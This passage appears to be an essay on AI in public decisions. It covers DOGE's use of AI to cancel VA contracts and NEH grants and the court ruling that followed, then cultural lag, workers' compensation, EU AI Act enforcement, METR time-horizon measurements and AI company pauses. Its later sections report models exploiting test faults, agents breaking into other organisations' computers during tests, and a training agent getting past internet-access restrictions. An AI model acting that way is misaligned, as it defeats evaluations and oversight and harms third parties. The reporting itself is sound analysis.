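Lavingia argued that the VA had too many contracts, 90,000, to review by hand within 30 days. Kasperowicz put the number at 76,000. Nobody published an estimate of the staff time a manual review would take, but a rough one is possible. Thirty days contain about 21 working days, or 168 hours per person. At 250 words a minute, a person needs ten minutes to read the 2,500 words that the model received for each contract.

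| Time spent on each contract | Total hours | Full-time staff needed for 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes (reading what the model read) | 12,700–15,000 | 75–90 |
| 1 hour | 76,000–90,000 | 450–540 |
| 4 hours | 304,000–360,000 | 1,800–2,100 |

Lavingia was right that he and a few colleagues could not have reviewed every contract by hand. But the department had nearly 500,000 employees, and about 500 of them could have reviewed all the contracts in a month, at an hour per contract. It would have been harder to find 500 people who understood procurement and could leave their usual work.

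Having AI screen contracts and people review the ones it flags looks better than relying on either alone. Spending four hours on each of 2,000 flagged contracts would take 8,000 hours, or about 48 people working for a month. If the tool screened the whole collection, it reduced the work of careful review by about 97%, and reviewers who were competent and free to disagree would keep any useful contract it wrongly flagged. This is the best argument for what Lavingia built, but it also means that the shortage of time did not excuse a superficial review of the contracts the VA cancelled.

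### ChatGPT and the humanities grants

In April 2025 the government ended more than 1,400 NEH grants, worth over $100 million. Justin Fox and Nate Cavanaugh, the two DOGE staffers who directed the cuts, came from the technology business. The Spokesman-Review's *Judge rules DOGE’s cuts to humanities grants were unconstitutional* reports that they asked ChatGPT about each grant description, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" They requested a yes or no and a brief explanation, in fewer than 120 characters, and did not define DEI for it.

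DOGE staff also searched the grant descriptions for words such as "Tribal", "Immigrant" and "Gay", but not for "white" or "heterosexual", according to *American Council of Learned Societies v. McDonald*, a case summary by the Constitutional Accountability Center, an advocacy group. They acknowledged reading none of the applications or supporting material, CBS News reported in *Federal judge finds DOGE's elimination of humanities grants "unlawful"*.

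Lack of time is a poor excuse. Spending half an hour on each of the 1,400 grants would have taken 700 hours, or about nine weeks if Fox and Cavanaugh had split the work. The NEH also had staff who knew the grants, since it had awarded them by competition. But its acting chairman, Michael McDonald, took direction from the two men, and DOGE put his signature on the termination letters. So the terminations seem to have lacked even the human review that the VA describes in its own case, an account that is contested.

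Three scholarly associations sued over cuts to NEH grants in May 2025, and the Authors Guild brought a related case. The American Historical Association's *Major Update in our NEH Lawsuit* (2026) describes how depositions and documents from the lawsuit revealed DOGE's role. The associations used this evidence in March 2026 to ask for judgment without a trial. Government lawyers replied that the cuts lawfully carried out the president's directives, removed grants associated with DEI and reduced discretionary spending. They also argued that ChatGPT, not the government, had done any sorting of grants by viewpoint.

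In May 2026 Colleen McMahon, a federal judge in New York, ruled that DOGE had no legal authority to end the grants and that the terminations violated freedom of speech and the right to equal protection. She compared the government's argument about ChatGPT to a comedian's old excuse, "The devil made me do it". WTOP News' *Judge rules Trump administration’s cancellation of humanities grants was unconstitutional* (2026) quotes her conclusion that ChatGPT was "the Government's chosen instrument" and that using it was no excuse. Under this ruling, at least, those who hand a classification to an AI system remain legally responsible for it.

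McMahon ordered the government to withdraw the termination letters but did not require it to pay the grants immediately. Her ruling may not be final, because the Constitutional Accountability Center lists the case as pending before the federal appeals court for the region.

### Would a flawless model have prevented the errors?

The mistakes in these two reviews came from the model, the criteria that officials gave it, and the officials' ignorance of the subject. These sources are easier to separate if we imagine a model that reads whatever it receives without error and follows its instructions exactly.

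A more capable model would have corrected most of the errors in contract values, but not all, because the tool sometimes supplied an outdated version of a contract. It would also have marked the purpose of the ceiling-lift contract as unclear, if its instructions allowed that answer. Newer models have probably made many of these improvements.

A better model applies bad criteria more thoroughly. Lavingia told the model to flag DEI contracts, but it flagged very few. Procurement experts told ProPublica that such information seldom appears in a contract's first pages. A flawless model given the full text would probably have found more. If 300 of 1,000 humanities grants touched on DEI, a careless model that found 70% of them and wrongly flagged 5% of the others would lead to 245 cancellations, while a flawless model would lead to 300. McMahon ruled that ending a grant because it touches on DEI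 is unlawful, so all 300 of those cancellations would be unlawful.

An elected government may set priorities that scholars dislike, and supporters of the cuts can fairly tell critics who merely disagree with those priorities that opposition to DEI spending was a policy rather than an error. But this does not answer the legal ruling or justify criteria that defeated the officials' own purposes. For example, the tool flagged more than 500 contracts as work that VA staff could easily do, but the department had a hiring freeze and planned to cut about 80,000 jobs. Lavingia told ProPublica that he did not want to cancel contracts if that would make the VA less efficient or force it to hire.

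The criteria were also revised only to flag more contracts. Lavingia thought one set of additions came from a DOGE colleague who had complained that an earlier version was not aggressive enough. ProPublica found that every clarification prompted by past errors addressed contracts the model had missed, not ones it had wrongly flagged. Even a flawless model would have followed these additions, because they were part of its instructions.

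Ignorance of the subject is the hardest of the three to assign. Cary Coglianese, a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania, told ProPublica that deciding which jobs the VA could do itself takes a sophisticated understanding of medical care, management and staffing. A capable model might identify that hospitals generally need working lifts and internet access, but it can't determine from a contract's first pages whether a particular research centre employs someone who can repair its gene sequencer. Somebody has to supply that fact, and an official who doesn't know the field may not realise it is missing.

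A good human adviser would have done more than follow instructions. An experienced grants officer who was asked whether a book about HIV in prisons "relates at all" to DEI might have asked what the term meant and what would happen to the book if the answer was yes. The optimists' best reply is that a well-designed AI system could ask the same questions. But Fox and Cavanaugh requested a verdict in fewer than 120 characters, which discourages questions, and they could have ignored any that the system asked.

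### How much to blame on AI

DOGE was cutting VA contracts before it had Lavingia's tool, and a keyword search for "Tribal" doesn't require a language model. The officials' authority to cancel contracts and grants came from the president's backing, though according to McMahon they had no such authority at the NEH. It is unclear how many of the 1,400 grants would have survived without ChatGPT. CBS News reports that DOGE used it to help come up with rationales for terminations, but staff who already wanted to cut a grant could have written their own. AI let a few people get through far more files than they could have read. In terms of the model of harm from error, it raised the number of decisions without adding to the expertise of the people making them.

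The harm in both cases was limited, and far less serious than the permanent disasters in the pessimists' argument. Veterans may have lost some research and services, though the VA maintains that it cancelled contracts responsibly. Scholars lost income and time. A new contract can replace an old one and a court can restore a grant, but a researcher who has taken another job may not come back.

AI could also help many veterans by speeding up the VA's disability claims. The VA receives over 2 million claims a year and takes 130 days on average to decide one. In March 2025 a senior official wrote to DOGE that a small pilot had brought the time for 3% of recent claims below 30 days, and that better technology, including AI, might raise the share to 30%. That would be about 600,000 claims a year. If 1% of those decisions were wrong, 6,000 veterans would be affected, but hundreds of thousands would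 get an answer months sooner.

Outsiders found the problems fairly quickly at the VA but slowly at the NEH. ProPublica published its investigation eleven weeks after Lavingia wrote the tool, while the ruling on the NEH grants came about thirteen months after the cancellations. Both corrections depended on access to the instructions officials had given the AI. A source gave ProPublica the code, and Lavingia had already put a version online with Musk's approval, hoping others would improve it. The lawsuit forced the government to disclose its records on the NEH grants. DOGE later dismissed Lavingia after he gave a magazine interview about his work, and the VA declined to say whether it would keep using his tool.

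## Workers' compensation, the EU AI Act and the speed of institutions

Journalists took eleven weeks to expose the VA's contract tool, and a court took thirteen months to rule on the humanities grants. Both could rely on existing laws. Where no suitable law exists, devising and passing one usually takes much longer. Under the pessimists' argument, institutions might still stop a principal's mistakes even if the principal's judgment never improves, so it matters how quickly institutions adapt to a new technology.

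### Cultural lag

The American sociologist William Ogburn gave the classic account of this delay in 1922. He called a society's machines, buildings and goods its material culture, and the laws, customs and organisations by which people adjust to them its adaptive culture.

1. A law or custom suits the material conditions fairly well.
2. A new technology changes the conditions.
3. The law or custom stays the same, or changes too little, for years or decades.
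4. In the meantime, people suffer harm that a better law would have prevented.

Ogburn called the delay cultural lag. In one of his examples, settlers sensibly cleared American forests when wood was plentiful, but the clearing went on for at least 25 years after it had become wasteful. He allowed that law might not always come second, since people could in theory prepare for a technology before it arrives, but he thought this would take a very high degree of planning and prediction.

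*William Fielding Ogburn*, published by the Society for the History of Technology, explains that, under this theory, rapid invention creates new lags as old ones close. A society could therefore stay the same distance behind its technology forever. The pessimists' argument depends on the stronger claim that each lag does more harm than the last.

### Half a century of industrial accidents

Ogburn tested his theory mainly on accidents at work. When most Americans worked on farms or in small workshops, serious accidents were rare, and employers and workers usually knew each other. An injured worker could sue for negligence if he showed that a particular person was at fault. That rule worked tolerably well when, for example, somebody let a vicious bull loose, but it worked badly in steel mills and on railways, where accidents were common and often nobody in particular was to blame.

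Judges then made it harder to sue. Starting with an English case in 1837 and an American one in 1841, they developed three defences for employers. An employer owed nothing if the worker had accepted the ordinary risks of the job, had been careless, or had been injured by a fellow worker's negligence. Many states later weakened these defences, though often only slightly. In the first decade of the twentieth century, insurers in New York reported paying for only one injury in eight. The state's labour department investigated 902 accidents and found that 44% of the victims had received nothing, not even medical expenses.

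Under workers' compensation, the employer owes a set payment for each type of injury, no matter who was at fault. Germany had such a system by 1884, and Britain and France followed in the 1890s. In the United States, Congress covered the federal government's employees in 1908, but courts struck down early laws in Maryland, Montana and New York. Only five states had laws in force at the beginning of 1912, but 22 had them by 1915 and 42 of the 48 by January 1922.

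Nobody had counted industrial accidents in 1870, so Ogburn estimated them. About 3.5 million men worked in manufacturing, mining, transport and trade that year. In the 1910s, accidents killed about one in 1,000 such men each year, and for every death, about 30 injuries kept someone off work for at least four weeks. At those rates, there would have been 3,500 deaths and about 100,000 long absences in 1870. Ogburn estimated a total of 300,000 deaths and 9 million long absences for the forty years to 1910. He judged that the country had needed compensation laws by some point between 1850 and 1870 and got them around 1915, about half a century late.

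The delay did not cause all those deaths. Compensation mainly helps victims, and it prevents accidents only by making them expensive for employers. Some evidence suggests that it did prevent them. Safety campaigns began at about the same time as the laws, and the accident rate in one group of iron and steel plants fell by about half between 1912 and 1917. Ogburn accepted that employers also had other reasons to protect skilled workers from injury. But if earlier laws had prevented even a tenth of the deaths, they would have saved 30,000 lives.

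Ignorance explains most of the delay in restricting CFCs but very little of the delay in adopting workers' compensation. Anyone in a mill town could see the injuries, and Germany had demonstrated a remedy about thirty years before most American states adopted it. Ogburn gave other reasons. Many state legislatures met only every two years. Employers would bear the cost of reform, while the benefits would go to workers, who had less influence. People were also attached to old principles such as individual responsibility. Better forecasts from a statistician or an AI system would not have removed these obstacles.

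Once workers' compensation laws made employers pay for each injury, even an owner who cared nothing for his workers had a reason to put guards on his machines. So the laws also did not depend on employers becoming kinder or wiser.

### Objections to the theory

Calling a law "maladjusted" is a judgment that depends on what the speaker wants the law to do. A railway owner in 1880 might have thought the defence about fellow workers well adjusted, because it made railways cheaper to run. The sociologist C. Wright Mills complained in 1959 that the theory's claims about a sequence of events are disguised opinions about what ought to change. *Theoretical inertia in American sociology*, a study of the theory's long popularity, argues that this was part of its appeal, because it let social scientists take sides while appearing impartial.

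The objection is fair, but people can largely avoid it by naming the harm. For example, 44% of the injured received nothing, and readers can decide for themselves whether that was acceptable. Similarly, the complaint that the law is behind AI means little until somebody specifies what a new law would prevent.

Law also sometimes comes first, as when governments signed the Montreal Protocol before scientists had settled the cause of the ozone hole. Even Ogburn's main example fits his theory less neatly than he thought. As American industry grew, judges changed the law early, in favour of employers, and reformers then spent decades undoing those changes.

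A third objection is that people choose their technology. American railways kept coupling wagons by hand, which crushed many workers, long after inventors had patented automatic couplers. Congress required automatic couplers in 1893. The old ones lasted partly because the law let railways avoid paying for the injuries, so the law influenced which couplers railways used as well as lagging behind the technology. The pace of AI is also a choice, because a few companies decide what to train and when to release it.

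### Collingridge's dilemma

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge explained why it is difficult for legislators to act sooner, as Ogburn's theory might suggest they should. While a technology is new, people can change it easily but don't know what harm it will do. By the time they know, other things have come to depend on it, and changing it is slow and expensive. He gave the example of a British royal commission on motor cars in the early 1900s, which thought the worst problem was the dust that cars threw up from untarred roads. A century later, governments know much more about the harm cars do, but they have suburbs where people need a car.

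Collingridge advised people to favour choices they can correct, meaning choices whose errors come to light quickly, do little damage and leave other options open. This makes accurate prediction less important, which helps if people lack foresight. But his advice is hard to follow when a technology changes quickly. If evidence of harm takes five years to gather and companies replace their models every few months, the evidence will always be about systems that are no longer the main concern.

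### The EU AI Act

The European Union (EU) moved to regulate AI unusually early. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, a year and a half before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The proposal sorted AI systems by use. It would ban a few uses and impose strict duties on "high-risk" ones, such as selecting job applicants or deciding who receives welfare benefits.

The 2021 proposal had no rules for general-purpose models, which one company trains and thousands of others put to different uses. Legislators added them during the negotiations, mostly after ChatGPT had made the gap obvious. In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy tried to leave such models to voluntary codes of conduct, partly to protect European developers, but the negotiators agreed on binding rules the next month. This is an example of the problem Collingridge described. The drafters could have written almost any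 rule for these models in 2021, but they didn't see the need until companies and governments had something to lose.

The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, and the duties on general-purpose models began a year later. The Commission could not investigate or fine anyone for breaking them until 2 August 2026 (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). It can now evaluate models, restrict access to them and impose fines (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The maximum fine is 3% of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

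The Commission used its new powers within a month. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two sets of formal questions. One set went to developers and covered security, outside evaluations and how they monitor models after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. Mondaq dates the questions to 29 August, while Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives 24 August. By late November the Commission was also questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, according to Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026).

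The EU postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems. They were due to begin in August 2026, but Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports that they will now start on 2 December 2027, or on 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. Supporters of the delay pointed out that the technical standards companies needed were not ready. But this part of the Act bears most directly on the judgment of the people using AI, because it requires organisations to assign trained, competent staff to oversee high-risk systems, with the authority to overrule those systems.

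The same package of amendments bans AI systems that generate sexual images of people without their consent. The ban applies from 2 December 2026, less than a year after the Commission opened an investigation into such images on the social network X in January 2026. Legislators can evidently move fast when the harm is obvious and few people will defend it.

### How long a task AI can complete

The usual yardstick for AI's progress over the same years comes from METR, a research organisation in Berkeley, California. It measures a model's "time horizon", which *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced. METR asks skilled people to do well over a hundred tasks, mostly in software, and records how long they take. It then gives AI models the same tasks and fits a curve:

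chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)<sup>b</sup>).

Here t is the time a person needs, and b measures how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The time horizon, h, is the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. It measures difficulty, not the model's speed, so a model with a 16-hour horizon may finish a 16-hour task much faster than a person would.

| Date | The EU AI Act | Time horizon of a leading model |
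|---|---|---|
| April 2021 | Commission proposes the Act | Under 30 seconds |
| December 2023 | Negotiators agree on rules for general-purpose models | About 4 minutes (GPT-4, released in March) |
| August 2025 | Duties on those models begin | About 3 hours (GPT-5) |
| August 2026 | Commission can enforce those duties | At least 16 hours (Claude Mythos Preview, published in May) |
| December 2027 | First high-risk duties begin | Unknown |

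Marcus objects in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that 50% success is a low standard. An employer would soon dismiss a programmer who failed at half their tasks. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam gives Mythos Preview a horizon of about 4 hours for 80% success. Combined with the 16-hour figure, this implies a b of about 1, which would mean 94% success on one-hour tasks and 99% only on tasks of about ten minutes. The last two figures are extrapolations, because METR has too few short tasks to measure such high reliability.

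The 16-hour figure is also the limit of the test. To locate a model's horizon, METR needs some tasks that the model usually fails, and by May 2026 it had very few left. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warned that values above 16 hours were unreliable. Earlier results were already imprecise; Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, notes that Claude Opus 4.6's estimate of 12 hours had a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours. Cheating was also a problem when METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June. The model exploited faults in the tests so often that its result depended heavily on how METR treated those attempts.

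METR published a new version with much longer tasks on 20 November 2026, in Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles every 3.6 months. If that continues, models will be able to finish tasks of about 11 working weeks when the first high-risk duties begin, and of a full working year by August 2028. At the seven-month doubling time that METR originally found for 2019 to 2025, the tasks would be about three and a half weeks long on the first date and seven and a half weeks on the second. Legislators who set a date two years ahead can't know which of these levels of capability to prepare for.

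The new version also tested judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff considered none of them useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. This is probably because developers can train models intensively on problems with answers a computer can check. Forecasting, where AI has caught up with the best people, is one such problem. So separability may apply to AI systems too, at least for now. Their ability to carry out tasks is improving much faster than their ability to judge which tasks are worth doing, which is the ability the optimists need from an AI adviser.

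### Whether adoption slows everything down

The Commission's enforcement powers began 44 months after the release of ChatGPT. That is far less than half a century, so by that measure institutions have become much faster. But the technology also changes faster, so it makes sense to count how many times it doubled during the delay.

| Delay | Length | What grew | Doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers' compensation, 1870 to 1910 | 40 years | Men in industrial work, from 3.5 million to over 15 million | 2 |
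| ChatGPT to EU enforcement | 44 months | Time horizon, from 30 seconds to at least 16 hours | About 11 |
| ChatGPT to EU enforcement | 44 months | Share of US firms using AI, at its 2026 growth rate | 1.6 |

Measured by the second row, the EU fell much further behind than American states did. This is the kind of unequal acceleration described in the "century in a decade" thought experiment. Measured by the third row, the EU did slightly better than the states. The third row is closer to Ogburn's measure, because he counted people exposed to machines, not what the machines could do.

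The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue for the third kind of measure in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI to transform the economy over decades, as electricity did. Better models have to become useful products, people have to learn to use them, and organisations have to rearrange their work. Factories gained little from electric motors until owners redesigned whole buildings around them. Adoption is slower still where mistakes are dangerous, as in medicine, because users and regulators demand evidence. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, harm from AI will also spread slowly enough for institutions to respond.

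The 2026 figures for ordinary companies mostly support them. *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, August 2026) reports that the share of American firms using AI rose from 18% to 22% in eight months, a rate that would double it about every 28 months. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* found that 40% of firms with revenue above $1 billion were expanding their use of AI agents (systems that carry out tasks by themselves), up from 27% a year earlier. But the share reporting any effect on operating profit stayed at 37%. Research by Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, presumably because people still had to decide what to build and check that it worked.

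Unreliability may be part of the reason. Naam compared METR's figures with data on how OpenAI and Google staff use AI at work. He calculated that AI succeeds 80% of the time only on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google, compared with several hours on METR's scale. Real assignments are often vague, and people who know a project well finish its tasks faster than METR's testers would. Naam adjusted the OpenAI figure himself, and the two companies' tasks may differ, but these details are too minor to explain a gap of more than thirtyfold.

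Averages reveal little about the fastest users, though, because the share of firms using AI doesn't change when a company that already uses it begins to use ten times as much. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) ("OpenAI's AI agents already complete 46% of short research tasks on their own") reports that the typical OpenAI researcher used about $2,400 worth of agents' work a day in October, up from $1,500 in September, and that the heaviest tenth used about $23,000. AI companies are far from typical users, but they have the most capable systems.

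Some of the harm in this dispute can also happen without adoption in Narayanan and Kapoor's sense. Lavingia wrote the VA's contract tool in two days, and the department didn't have to rearrange its work before officials could use the list. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during one of OpenAI's own tests, so the break-in didn't depend on any customer buying a product. Slow adoption therefore gives institutions time to deal with AI's effects on most workplaces, but it gives much less protection against someone who already has authority and uses AI, or against accidents inside the companies that build it.

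### Pauses and calls to slow down

AI companies responded to the summer's accidents much faster than any legislature could have. OpenAI found on 20 July that its agents had probably carried out the attack. On 18 August it announced that it had paused some of its training for two weeks. *Path to Astra* (September 2026) says the company's largest planned training run stayed on hold until 28 August. Anthropic disclosed in July that its models had breached three organisations during badly configured tests. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) says Anthropic halted external tests of its models' hacking ability and suspended riskier kinds of training for several weeks.

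In September, an OpenAI agent in training got past restrictions on its internet access. The company stopped that training run, then paused all other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models until it had better safeguards. Reuters reported that OpenAI also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests.

These decisions support the optimists' case, since people with a lot of money at stake noticed a danger and stopped. The decisions took weeks, and no law required them. But each company chose what to pause and when to resume, and by November OpenAI was already describing the ideas behind a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra. The pauses were also short. If the time horizon doubles every 3.6 months, a two-week halt to all progress leaves the horizon about 9% shorter than it would have been. It would take about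 35 such halts to gain as much time as the EU lost by postponing its first high-risk duties for 16 months, so a short pause is useful mainly for the repairs people make during it.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September 2026, Amodei proposed longer-lasting steps. Outside evaluators would work inside AI companies, the industry would coordinate how fast it advances, and governments would cooperate internationally. Anthropic committed to the first step alone, and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, promised to match it. The second step is much harder, because a company that slows down by itself loses ground to its rivals. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta suggested that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, and President Trump said the United States would not be "putting on brakes". On 29 September Trump and six technology companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls and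 outside auditors.

METR published its first study from inside Anthropic on 5 November. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) ("Anthropic has not put the brakes on AI") reports the main finding, that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR thought the true figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times, and attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI in research. Much of the acceleration came before Amodei's essay, and he had asked for coordinated restraint, so the finding doesn't make him a hypocrite. But it suggests that AI development was speeding up while developers discussed slowing it down.

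Outsiders can't properly check the finding because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR considered most useful, saying it could help competitors. Naam cites two economists, Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who think increased spending and other inputs explain much of the acceleration. METR is confident that faster growth in computing power was not the cause, but computing power is only one of the things a company can spend more on.

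The report nevertheless led several prominent researchers to expect dangerous systems sooner. According to Zvi's *Quickly, There's No Time*, Paul Christiano, who sits on OpenAI's board but was speaking for himself, called for a pause until AI security and alignment are much better. Christiano thinks a disaster that kills very large numbers of people is reasonably possible within six months. Even the people who fear AI most generally expect the extreme risks to be a few years away, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026).

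Anthropic has said it is giving six METR staff access much like an employee's, but outside evaluators in the United States still depend largely on the companies' permission. OpenAI's lawyers and communications staff had to approve what METR published about its June evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol. The European Commission has legal powers, but Stan (2026) reports in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that its evaluation unit had only 36 staff in July. METR's study of Anthropic took four researchers 11 weeks, so 36 people could in principle complete about three dozen such studies a year if they did nothing else. Only a handful of companies train the most capable models, so the unit's size is less of a problem than recruiting people with METR's skills and getting companies to cooperate without a court fight.
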